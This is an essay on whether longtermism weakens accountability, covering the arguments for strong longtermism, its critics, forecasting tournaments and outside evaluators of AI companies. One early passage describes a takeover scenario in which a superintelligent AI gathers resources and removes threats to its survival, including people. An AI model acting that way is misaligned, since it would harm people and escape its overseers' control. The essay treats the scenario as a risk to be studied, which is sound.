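# Does Longtermism Put Off Accountability? The Objection That AI Alignment and Space Settlement Are Speculative

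## What do longtermists claim, and what exactly is the objection?

Longtermism, in moral philosophy, is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has done much to popularise the view, defined it this way in a Publishers Weekly interview, *Future People Count* (2022), giving as his reason that future generations "get no say in our present-day decision-making". People who call for action on climate change or poverty usually look ahead some decades, perhaps a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by both supporters and critics, put the longtermist horizon at thousands or even millions of years.

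Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. Effective altruists began with global poverty and factory farming. Some came to think that the far future offered larger gains, and that the best way to secure them was to prevent humanity from destroying itself, with badly controlled artificial intelligence as the main danger. Critics object that these priorities let people avoid answering for what they do now, that they rest on speculation, and that people are really drawn to them by a taste for a grand future.

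### The longtermist thesis

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley observe that an enormous number of people could exist in the future, and make the moral claim that an event's importance does not depend on when it happens. The first is an empirical premise, a claim about how the world is or what an action will cause. The second is a value premise, a claim about what matters. Every priority needs both kinds of premise, and longtermism needs another empirical one, that people acting today can change how the far future goes.

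Strong longtermism is a bolder view, on which what matters most about our present actions is how they affect the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make two claims about the most important decisions people now face, which they take to be how a society or a donor spends money and how a person chooses a career. They argue that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that any such option does much more good in the far future (from about 100 years on) than in the near future.

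The part about which options are best can be true even if the part about where the benefit lies is false. This would happen if one vaccine programme were both the best use of money overall and the best thing anyone could do for people in the year 3000, but nearly all of its benefit fell within fifty years.

To support both parts, Greaves and MacAskill argue that the largest far-future benefit a society can obtain without net harm to the near future is many times the largest near-future benefit it can obtain. Some invented numbers illustrate the proof. If the best near-future benefit is 1 and the best far-future benefit without net near-term harm is 100, then the best option overall is worth at least 100, and any option within a tenth of the best is worth at least 90. At most 1 of those 90 can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future.

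To show that this option is also near-best for the far future, Greaves and MacAskill have to leave out options that do net harm in the near term. Otherwise, an option might be worth 10,000 to the far future but do 9,950 of damage now. Its total of 50 would make it a poor choice overall, yet it would do far more for the far future than the harmless option. Leaving such options out is a step in a proof, not a moral ban on harming people alive today. They use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, for the near-future side of the comparison.

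Longtermists judge benefits in advance, and for most of the argument they do so by expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A project with one chance in a thousand of saving 10,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as a project certain to save ten. Few people object to this reasoning when they buy insurance, but it becomes contentious when the probability is tiny and the payoff enormous. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting such cases decide what to do, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to their argument.

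An obvious doubt is that the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill agree that many do, so they look for what they call persistent states, conditions that last an extremely long time once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, since an extinct species does not come back. Humanity's survival is another, though a less secure one. An action that makes extinction more or less likely therefore has an effect that does not fade.

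This is why existential risk is so central to longtermism. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of the value humanity's future could have had. The definition includes futures in which people survive but their lives are permanently bad. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives the example of a dystopia like the one in *1984*.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Greaves and MacAskill describe two dangers from AI that greatly exceeds human ability. In a takeover, the system gathers resources and removes threats to its survival, including people. In what they call entrenchment, a dictator uses such a system to make a regime permanent. Alignment research is relevant to takeover but would do little about entrenchment, because the dictator's AI is already doing what he intends. The policy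 work that Greaves and MacAskill also recommend seems better suited to that case.

Space settlement means permanent, self-sustaining communities beyond Earth. Its role in the argument differs from that of alignment research, which a donor can fund today in the hope of lowering a risk. Settlement comes into Greaves and MacAskill's paper mostly as a reason to think the future could be very large, because people spread over many planets would not be bound by the limits of one. As Greaves and MacAskill note, the philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in 2003, arguing that total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity ultimately settles space. The case for alignment research could still hold even if the case for a Mars colony failed.

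How much anyone should spend on these things is less settled than the name "strong longtermism" implies. Greaves and MacAskill make their claim about the world as it is, and they are unsure whether it would still hold if the world already devoted 10% of its output to the best long-term projects, which is far more than it spends now. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is more plausible. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, points out that MacAskill defends a weaker form of longtermism in books for the public and a stronger one in scholarly writing.

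### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", his term for whoever the actor has to answer to. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences, such as a fine or the loss of an office. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, include standards among the features of accountability. A forum needs standards to judge the actor's conduct.

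When a company sells software for screening job applicants, the company is the actor, a regulator is the forum, and discrimination law is the standard. The information is the record of whom the software rejected, and the consequence is a fine or an order to withdraw the product. Accountability can fail if any of these is missing. The regulator can't judge the company without the records, and the company can ignore the regulator if it doesn't face a fine. Good intentions don't make up for a missing element, because a donor may care a great deal about people in the far future and still be answerable to nobody.

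### Three claims inside one objection

The objection contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that long horizons defer accountability. If people justify what they do now by results centuries away, nobody can check those results in time. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, comes closest to this wording in the institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, where she accuses AI industry figures of habitually moving accountability "right out into the future". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, argue that the movement to build human-level AI uses the language of safety "to evade accountability". Crary objects that longtermist charities can shape civic life "without real public answerability". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp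 (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that safety research lets AI companies look responsible while they avoid answering for more immediate harms.

Another objection is that longtermist priorities are speculative. The historian Roland Wenzlhuemer makes it most strongly in *Dreaming in millennia* (2026), arguing that the causal link between present action and the distant future "cannot be validated". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make a related complaint about false precision. In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism*, Kaspersen and Wallach (2022) contrast the certain gains of helping people now with speculative benefits for people who may never exist, and worry that longtermism could become a "Trojan horse" for vested interests.

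The remaining claim, that the priorities rest on aesthetic grounds, has the least support in print, and none of these critics puts it in quite those terms. Crary agrees with the complaint that the movement indulges its donors' "techno-utopian fantasies" but considers it incomplete. Torres, in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, calls longtermism a secular religion, and Kaspersen and Wallach mention "messianic convictions" that may become attached to legitimate concerns. These remarks concern why the view attracts people, and it would take a further argument to show that longtermists have no better grounds for their priorities.

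Hypothetical cases show how independent the claims are. A laboratory could do speculative work on a very unlikely catastrophe and still be fully accountable, if it published everything it did and answered to a strict regulator. A coal company could fund asteroid detection, which has good evidence behind it, to draw attention away from its emissions. An amateur astronomer might fund the same work out of love for the night sky, and the evidence for it would be just as good.

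The objection combines arguments from several authors, none of whom advances all of it and not all of whom would endorse the whole. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept the moral claim that future people matter, but object to the calculations that longtermists build on it. Crary goes much further and rejects the method of population ethics, the field that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. A longtermist who gave up the large numbers in those calculations might satisfy Loi, Müller and Spielkamp on that point without persuading Crary at all.

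### Three meanings of "speculative"

Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "speculative", which has at least three senses. It can mean unobserved (nobody has yet seen the thing the claim describes), untestable (nobody who has to act on the claim can check it in time), or improbable.

How likely a claim is and whether anyone can test it are separate questions. Nobody has yet observed the total solar eclipse of 2 August 2027, but it is almost certain to happen, and anyone in the right place will be able to check. It seems very likely that people in the year 3000, if there are any, will quarrel over inheritances, but nobody now alive can test that. A collision with an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide in the next hundred years is extremely unlikely, and Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million. Astronomers can still test for the danger by searching the sky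 for such objects, and they have already done most of the search.

Writers on both sides shift between these senses of "speculative". When Kaspersen and Wallach list asteroid strikes among "speculative long-term threats", they mean that a strike is unlikely any time soon. Wenzlhuemer mostly means that no one can test the link between cause and effect. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp call it a speculative assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as general as a person's, will exist. They chiefly mean that discussion treats something unobserved as given. Greaves and MacAskill grant that a case resting on "tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios" would be a worry, and the scenarios they have in mind include wide settlement of space.

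So each priority should be judged by the sense of "speculative" that fits it. For asteroid defence, the only serious version of the objection is that the danger is improbable. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill write that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide estimates of what safety work achieves per dollar, but the expert judgements they cite put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%. Anyone who trusts those judgements cannot call the danger improbable. The open question for AI is about testing, and in particular whether researchers have a good proxy measure, something observable now that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe yet.

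### Philosophers and founders

The objection also has more than one target. Academic longtermists such as Greaves, MacAskill, Bostrom and Toby Ord publish arguments with stated premises, which other philosophers attack. Technology founders have borrowed their language, often without the argument. Crary records that Elon Musk recommended MacAskill's 2022 book as "a close match for my philosophy". According to The Verge, Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked of one day capturing "the light cone of all future value in the universe", a light cone being the region of space and time that anything starting from here could ever reach. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn holds that climate change is not an existential risk short of a runaway scenario, a view Torres traces back to academic longtermists.

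Brennan thinks critics blur these people together. "TESCREAL" is Torres and Gebru's label for a bundle of seven ideologies, including longtermism, that they find in Silicon Valley. The label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who thinks delay will kill people. Brennan grants that they share some assumptions, such as that AI will greatly shape the future. But someone can accept the argument for worrying about AI without wanting anything else in the bundle. Kaspersen and Wallach do not doubt the good intentions of philosophers like MacAskill, but they are suspicious of billionaires who fund work on distant risks while building the technology in question.

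The distinction is not clean, because money connects the two sides. Torres reports that Bostrom's institute at Oxford received large sums from both Tallinn and Musk. MacAskill advised the charitable fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, and Crary lists millions of dollars that the fund had committed to organisations with ties to MacAskill. These ties raise fair questions about accountability, but they do not show whether the far-future benefits of alignment research exceed the near-future benefits of bednets.

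If West is right about AI executives, that is a reason to regulate their companies now, but it doesn't affect whether Greaves and MacAskill's comparison is correct. Strong longtermism would still have a serious problem if Wenzlhuemer is right about the arithmetic, even if every founder answered fully to regulators and courts.

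## How could a long horizon weaken accountability today?

People usually hold each other to account by looking at results. A minister who promised ten hospitals has to face voters who can count them. Someone who acts for the benefit of people in the year 3000 will never face anyone who can check the results, and critics of longtermism suspect that such a person answers to nobody. Together, their arguments describe a mechanism with four steps, each of which weakens something that accountability needs: the consequences, the forum, the information or the standard.

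### The mechanism of deferral

When the outcome of a decision comes centuries later, the donor or official who made it is dead, so courts can't fine them and voters can't remove them from office. If the decision turns out badly, the harm falls on people who had no part in it. Living donors can lose money or reputation, but only over what their contemporaries can see.

The people the donor meant to help can't complain either. Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that future people cannot speak up for themselves in politics or markets. They use this to support longtermism, since it helps explain why society does too little for the far future. But it also means future people can't dismiss anyone who claims to act for them. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) uses this point against MacAskill, who thinks society's values are malleable now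 and may later become rigid. The post accuses him and his movement of acting as "humanity's legislators" without anyone's consent.

Evidence is also a problem, because longtermists usually claim to have made a catastrophe slightly less likely and rarely claim to have prevented one. A slightly lower probability can't be observed afterward. Suppose a project cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%. Out of a thousand worlds facing that risk, 950 would survive without the project, 49 would perish despite it, and one would survive because of it. The people in that one world couldn't tell it apart from the 950.

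The last step concerns the standard a forum uses to judge. Curran (2025) cites an estimate of at least one quadrillion future people. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth a million lives in expectation. For someone who judges by expected value alone, an action that achieves this cut but kills a thousand people now does a thousand times more good than harm. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, quoted in The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, writes that utilitarianism seems to imply that any duty to help people who are badly off now gives way to duties to improve the far future. Crary concludes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that this reasoning could justify almost any means, including the near-term deaths of millions. She allows that not all longtermists contemplate such things, but thinks that even those who oppose them have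 put few safeguards into their theory.

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, gives a similar warning in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that present problems hardly seem to matter when people compare them with the prospect of extinction. He prefers measures that do good whether or not the present era is pivotal. In a passage that Crary quotes, he argues that helping people out of poverty and into education is as likely as almost anything to help a pivotal era go well. If the era turns out not to be pivotal, "it will have been a good thing to do anyway".

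Enormous stakes can weaken accountability because a long-term project's backers can cite them in answer to complaints about everything else they do. This is a separate problem from delay and missing evidence, which make it hard to tell whether the project worked.

### Two gifts of $100,000

A donor might give $100,000 to a charity that hands out bednets and $100,000 to a team working on AI alignment. At about $4,000 a life, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use, the first gift should save about 25 people. No comparable figure exists for the second. To find out whether the money did any good, the donor could check the following.

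| | Bednets | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | Whether the nets arrived and whether families sleep under them | Whether the team hired the staff it promised, and what it published |
| After five years | Whether malaria cases and child deaths fell where the nets went, compared with similar districts | Whether other researchers reproduced the results, and whether AI developers use the method |
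| After fifty years | Whether the children of that time are still alive, and something about how they have lived | Whether an AI catastrophe has happened |

Even for bednets, nobody can identify the children who would have died without a net, so the 25 lives are the charity's estimate, based on trials that compared villages with and without nets. But other people can correct that estimate while the charity still wants the donor's money. If surveyors find that half the families use the nets for fishing, the expected number of lives saved drops, and the donor can give to someone else next year.

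The early checks on the alignment team are real too. A team that produces nothing will have trouble hiding it for more than a year, and one that produces bad work may not be able to hide it for five. The donor can use these checks to judge how well the team is doing its research, but not whether the research has made a catastrophe less likely.

Waiting fifty years would give the donor little evidence of whether alignment research worked. Suppose the donor starts out thinking it equally likely that the whole field cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% or did nothing. Fifty years then pass without a catastrophe, which had a 96% chance of happening if the research worked and a 95% chance if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the donor's confidence that the research worked should rise from 50% to about 50.3%. That figure is for the whole field, and $100,000 funds only a tiny part of it.

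The example also shows that the steps don't all apply equally to AI. Many people who worry about AI expect the dangerous period within decades, so a 30-year-old donor could well live to see whether the danger was real. Delay is a much bigger obstacle to accountability when someone funds a settlement meant to flourish in a thousand years. The main obstacle for alignment is that nobody can trace a change in probability.

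### What critics think longtermists leave out

Crary argues that longtermists' method leads them to leave "harmful socioeconomic structures critically unexamined". In her view, they treat wellbeing as something an observer can measure from an abstract standpoint, so that they can compare it across places and centuries. But she holds that nobody can recognise racial oppression, for example, from such a standpoint, because doing so requires knowing the history of the institutions that keep it going.

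Crary's main example is climate change. In the books she discusses, MacAskill and Ord consider cleaner energy, geoengineering and international schemes to cut emissions, all of which would leave the present economic order in place. MacAskill does write that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because MacAskill goes on to recommend donations to effective charities.

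People who ask only how much good a fortune can buy don't ask how its owner made it. Crary thinks this is why longtermism appeals to the very rich, who can see themselves as saving the world rather than as complicit in its injustices. She adds that tax exemptions for private charities prevent voters from deciding how huge sums are spent. In a later talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) applies the argument to companies trying to build AGI. She compares their use of longtermism to gas companies' publicity about conservation, and denies that wellbeing projected for a digital future excuses the harms AI does now.

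Much of this argument doesn't depend on a long horizon. Crary makes the same complaint about effective altruism in general, and buying bednets does as little as funding alignment research to change whatever keeps malarial regions poor. Longtermists add the vast number of future people to the comparison, which makes present injustices look small. Someone could accept Crary's criticism of how rich people give and still think alignment research is one of the better things they could fund.

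The horizon matters more in the AlgorithmWatch paper. Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient risk for an AI company to worry about. The company keeps its profits if the AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it escapes. Either way, the company loses nothing soon, and its safety research earns it credit while present harms, such as systems that manipulate their users' emotions, go unaddressed. Loi and colleagues also object that a cost-benefit calculation allows benefits elsewhere to outweigh any right.

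This account of the incentives is plausible as long as safety work can't stop a company from selling a product. If the company had to hold back a product until it passed a safety test, concern about extinction could immediately cost it sales. The argument is therefore best read as an objection to voluntary safety work. It gives a regulator a reason to enforce that work with penalties, but little reason to want less of it.

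Loi and colleagues also make an argument that longtermists should find harder to dismiss, because it rests on their own concern for survival. Violations of human rights might erode democracy, weak democracies might fail to cooperate, and without cooperation humanity might be unable to deal with an existential threat. They suspect that longtermists underrate this risk because the causal chain is long and hard to model, though they admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research. If they are right, anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to protect courts and parliaments now.

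Kaspersen and Wallach, in their Carnegie Council essay, ask who has to make sacrifices for future generations and who gets to decide. McLaughlin, a critic from political theory, thinks longtermists have avoided such questions. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, McLaughlin calls their view "deeply political" and says they neglect power, democracy and the processes that produce deprivation. Ord's "grand strategy" is for humanity to first reduce existential risk to a safe level and then reflect at length on what it wants. McLaughlin finds this strategy antidemocratic and elitist, and thinks MacAskill's enthusiasm for political experiments implies a crude libertarianism.

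McLaughlin's objection matters for accountability because people who believe their plan follows from an impartial calculation may see no need to put it to a vote. They might ask experts to check the calculation, but experts have no special authority to decide how much risk or sacrifice other people should accept.

### The passages from Bostrom and Beckstead

Critics who say longtermists belittle present suffering often quote Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom lists disasters that include droughts, both world wars, and epidemics from smallpox to AIDS, and writes that for humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, takes the phrase to cover the Holocaust and the Atlantic slave trade. The Holocaust was part of the Second World War, but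 Bostrom does not list the slave trade.

In the same sentence, Bostrom calls these events tragic for the people immediately affected. He then explains that they were ripples because they did not significantly change the total of human suffering or happiness, or settle the long-term fate of the species. The passage is part of his explanation of why people are ill prepared for existential risks. He argues that they learned to manage ordinary hazards by trial and error, and that until the mid-twentieth century there were probably no significant existential risks apart from a large asteroid or comet.

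The passage is about proportion and doesn't excuse anyone for starting a war. But Singer's worry still applies, because someone who used that standpoint to decide what to do would find hardly any present atrocity large enough to matter.

Avital Balwit defends longtermism in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* and complains that Torres quotes Bostrom selectively. Torres cites a line in which Bostrom calls a recoverable disaster "a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next one, where he suggests that we should perhaps regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Torres also quotes him as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but omits the opening words "for standard utilitarians", and Balwit says Bostrom isn't one. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres replies that Balwit was defending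 her boss, since she worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom ran. That is a reason to check her quotations, but it doesn't answer her complaint that Torres left words out.

Other defenders concede more. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that later versions of longtermism, especially Ord's, avoid them.

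The other passage comes from Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He suggests that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. A life saved there may therefore have larger ripple effects on later generations. Kessler's quotation leaves out, without marking the gap, a sentence in which Beckstead says that saving lives in rich and poor countries is about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards.

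Balwit points out that other things are not equal, because a donation goes much further in a poor country. She adds that Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to global poverty charities while living on about $20,000 a year as a graduate student. Crary reports that Beckstead later attached a note to the thesis. In it, he denied that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and said that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. But she observes that he has not disavowed the reasoning.

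Crary is right about that. The context shows that Beckstead does not value rich people more for their own sake, but under his method the case for saving a woman in Malawi still depends partly on an estimate of what she will contribute to people born centuries from now. She cannot contest the estimate, and nobody will ever find out if it was wrong.

### How longtermists answer

Accountability is weak in ordinary politics too. A government that lets its flood defences decay saves money now and leaves the later costs to people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Gregory and Maheshwari, who criticise longtermist proposals for reforming democracy, grant that present voters' interests prevail when they conflict with those of future people. They mention pandemic preparedness as a programme governments are tempted to cut in a recession.

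This reply answers the complaints about delay and absent beneficiaries to the extent that it shows both problems arise in any decisions with distant effects, not just longtermist ones. Ignoring those effects does not make anyone answer for them. The reply is much less effective against the complaint about missing evidence. People can see the flood when it comes, and engineers can trace it to the year when maintenance stopped, but no such inquiry could establish that a grant in 2026 had lowered the risk of extinction by a millionth.

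Longtermists can also say that nobody has observed the long-run effects of bednets. A child who survives malaria may have descendants for thousands of years, and nobody knows whether they will do more good than harm. Longtermists call this uncertainty "moral cluelessness", according to The New Republic. Greaves and MacAskill count effects no matter when they occur, so on their view most of a bednet's value is as unknown as most of a research grant's.

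This seems correct as a point about total value, and it answers anyone who says that bednets are certain to do more good overall. It is a weaker answer to the objection about accountability, because what donors have to answer for depends on the reasons they give. Someone who pays for bednets so that fewer children die of malaria has made a claim that others can check within a few years. An alignment donor could also give a shorter-term reason. Balwit notes that some people defend alignment work for the sake of people alive now, because they think a catastrophe could come within decades. That reason would address the delay and give the donor living beneficiaries who can object, but the donor still couldn't tell whether the risk had fallen.

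A different reply, to the worry that huge stakes can justify anything, is that many longtermists accept side-constraints, which are moral limits on what anyone may do to people however good the results would be. Greaves and MacAskill do not assume consequentialism, the view that only results matter, and they separate claims about which outcomes are best from claims about what people ought to do. Balwit cites several papers that treat fanaticism as a serious problem, and says that major longtermist organisations publish reasons not to cause harm even for good ends. She also argues that longtermists are unlikely to take harm lightly, because they tend to give to charity and many avoid meat for the sake of animals.

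The appeal to character is weak. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was a vegan who gave heavily to longtermist causes, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. According to Crary, effective altruists had warned about his conduct years before FTX collapsed.

Side-constraints are a much better answer. If longtermists hold to them, no number of future people can justify fraud or killing, and that part of the mechanism fails. But they forbid harming people without requiring anyone to help them, so they have no bearing on whether a donor should pass over bednets. They are also only a standard, which someone else must still be able to enforce.

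The most ambitious reply is to create institutions that would answer to future generations, as Tyler John and MacAskill propose. Others have suggested citizens' assemblies for the future or constitutional protection for long-term goals. Barrett and Schmidt hold that such reforms are compatible with democracy, but Gregory and Maheshwari disagree. They argue that to outlast hostile voters, the new bodies would have to be permanent, run by experts and free from popular pressure, and their decisions would have to be very hard to reverse. They picture officials with twenty-year terms, and rules on AI safety that only a 90% majority could change. These officials would be accountable to "their own interpretation of posterity's interests", and future generations could not correct them.

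That objection is strong against any body with binding powers, which would take accountability away from living voters without giving any to future people. It is weaker against an assembly that only advises. Gregory and Maheshwari expect governments to ignore such a body or underfund it, and some surely would. Still, journalists and opposition parties could use its published advice to criticise a government that neglects the future, so living people would judge the government on behalf of future people, who can't. An advisory assembly could question the alignment team about its spending and methods, and could invite rival researchers to criticise its results. But it would know no better than the donor whether the chance of catastrophe had changed.

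## What checks exist now on long-term claims and on those who act on them?

Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, but people who make claims about it also make shorter-range predictions, which can be checked when their dates arrive. Companies and donors who invoke the far future leave records of their spending, test results and promises. Since 2022, forecasters, outside evaluators and state legislators have begun to examine these predictions and records, and many of them took up the work because they fear that AI could end humanity.

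### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting researchers often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The forecast is a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana gives a bill an 80% chance of passing and Ben gives it 60%. If it passes, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.16, where lower is better. If it fails, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben 0.36, so Ana's extra confidence hurts her score more when she is wrong than it helps when she is right. The formula also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance is q but announces p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A single good score may be luck, but luck mostly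 evens out over a hundred questions.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to human extinction. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests. Over four months they forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

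The organisers could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes, so for such questions they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what other forecasters would say. This gives participants a reason to study the arguments, but it also rewards them for matching informed opinion even when that opinion is wrong.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and that structured debate barely brought their views closer.

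Events have since settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The organisers compare the outcomes with the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI had progressed much faster than either group expected.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
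| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84. Both scores are very poor, since 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

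Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

### What a good record shows about extinction

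The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term estimates deserve trust, but the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Neither longtermists nor sceptics can therefore cite the tournament as evidence that the better forecasters agree with them about those risks.

Even in 2100, Brier scores would barely separate the two groups, and they could be calculated only if people were still alive. In that case, a 3% forecast of extinction from AI would score 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would score about 0.00001. Lower scores are better, so the superforecasters would win by less than a thousandth of a point.

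Short-range questions have another weakness as a proxy measure. The rule that nothing would change did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. So a forecaster can build a good record by usually predicting no change. That habit would work well in every century except one in which humanity died out, and a record from ordinary years can't show whether this is that century.

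The near-term results bear on the premises behind an estimate. A superforecaster may have given a low figure for extinction because she expected AI to improve slowly. If so, she has lost one of the reasons she had in 2022 and should reconsider the figure. She needn't raise it to 3%, since an AI system that can win a mathematics medal isn't necessarily dangerous.

Other published estimates are higher, though they mostly cover more than extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent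 and severe loss of human power.

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a narrower question, about the chance of the same outcomes happening because humans could not control advanced AI. The median answer was higher, at 10%. A narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that contains it, so the difference must come from the wording or from chance differences between the two samples. Either way, the survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it gives little support for any particular percentage.

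The Forecasting Research Institute has also set up a panel of experts whom it questions repeatedly, so that readers can see who changes their mind and when. More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. These checks can usefully expose forecasters who misjudge AI's progress, but they barely test the extinction estimates themselves.

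### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders with access to an AI company can check what it does this year much more easily than they can check a forecast for 2100. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI developer give outside evaluators the access an employee has. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

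Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they examine and don't depend on it for money. Anthropic began on 15 October with a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

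Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

On 5 November METR published two reports that show how such a check works. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the danger that AI systems take over AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR is an outside group that had access to private data, and the public could read about its disagreement with the company within four months of mid-July.

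The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as reported in the Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

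Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Anyone who fears a race to build dangerous AI should welcome that. But a company guarding its trade secrets would give the same reason, and a reader of the report can't tell which motive led to the redactions.

Before the arrangement began, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. It has about 35 staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker whose main funders invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects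 that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

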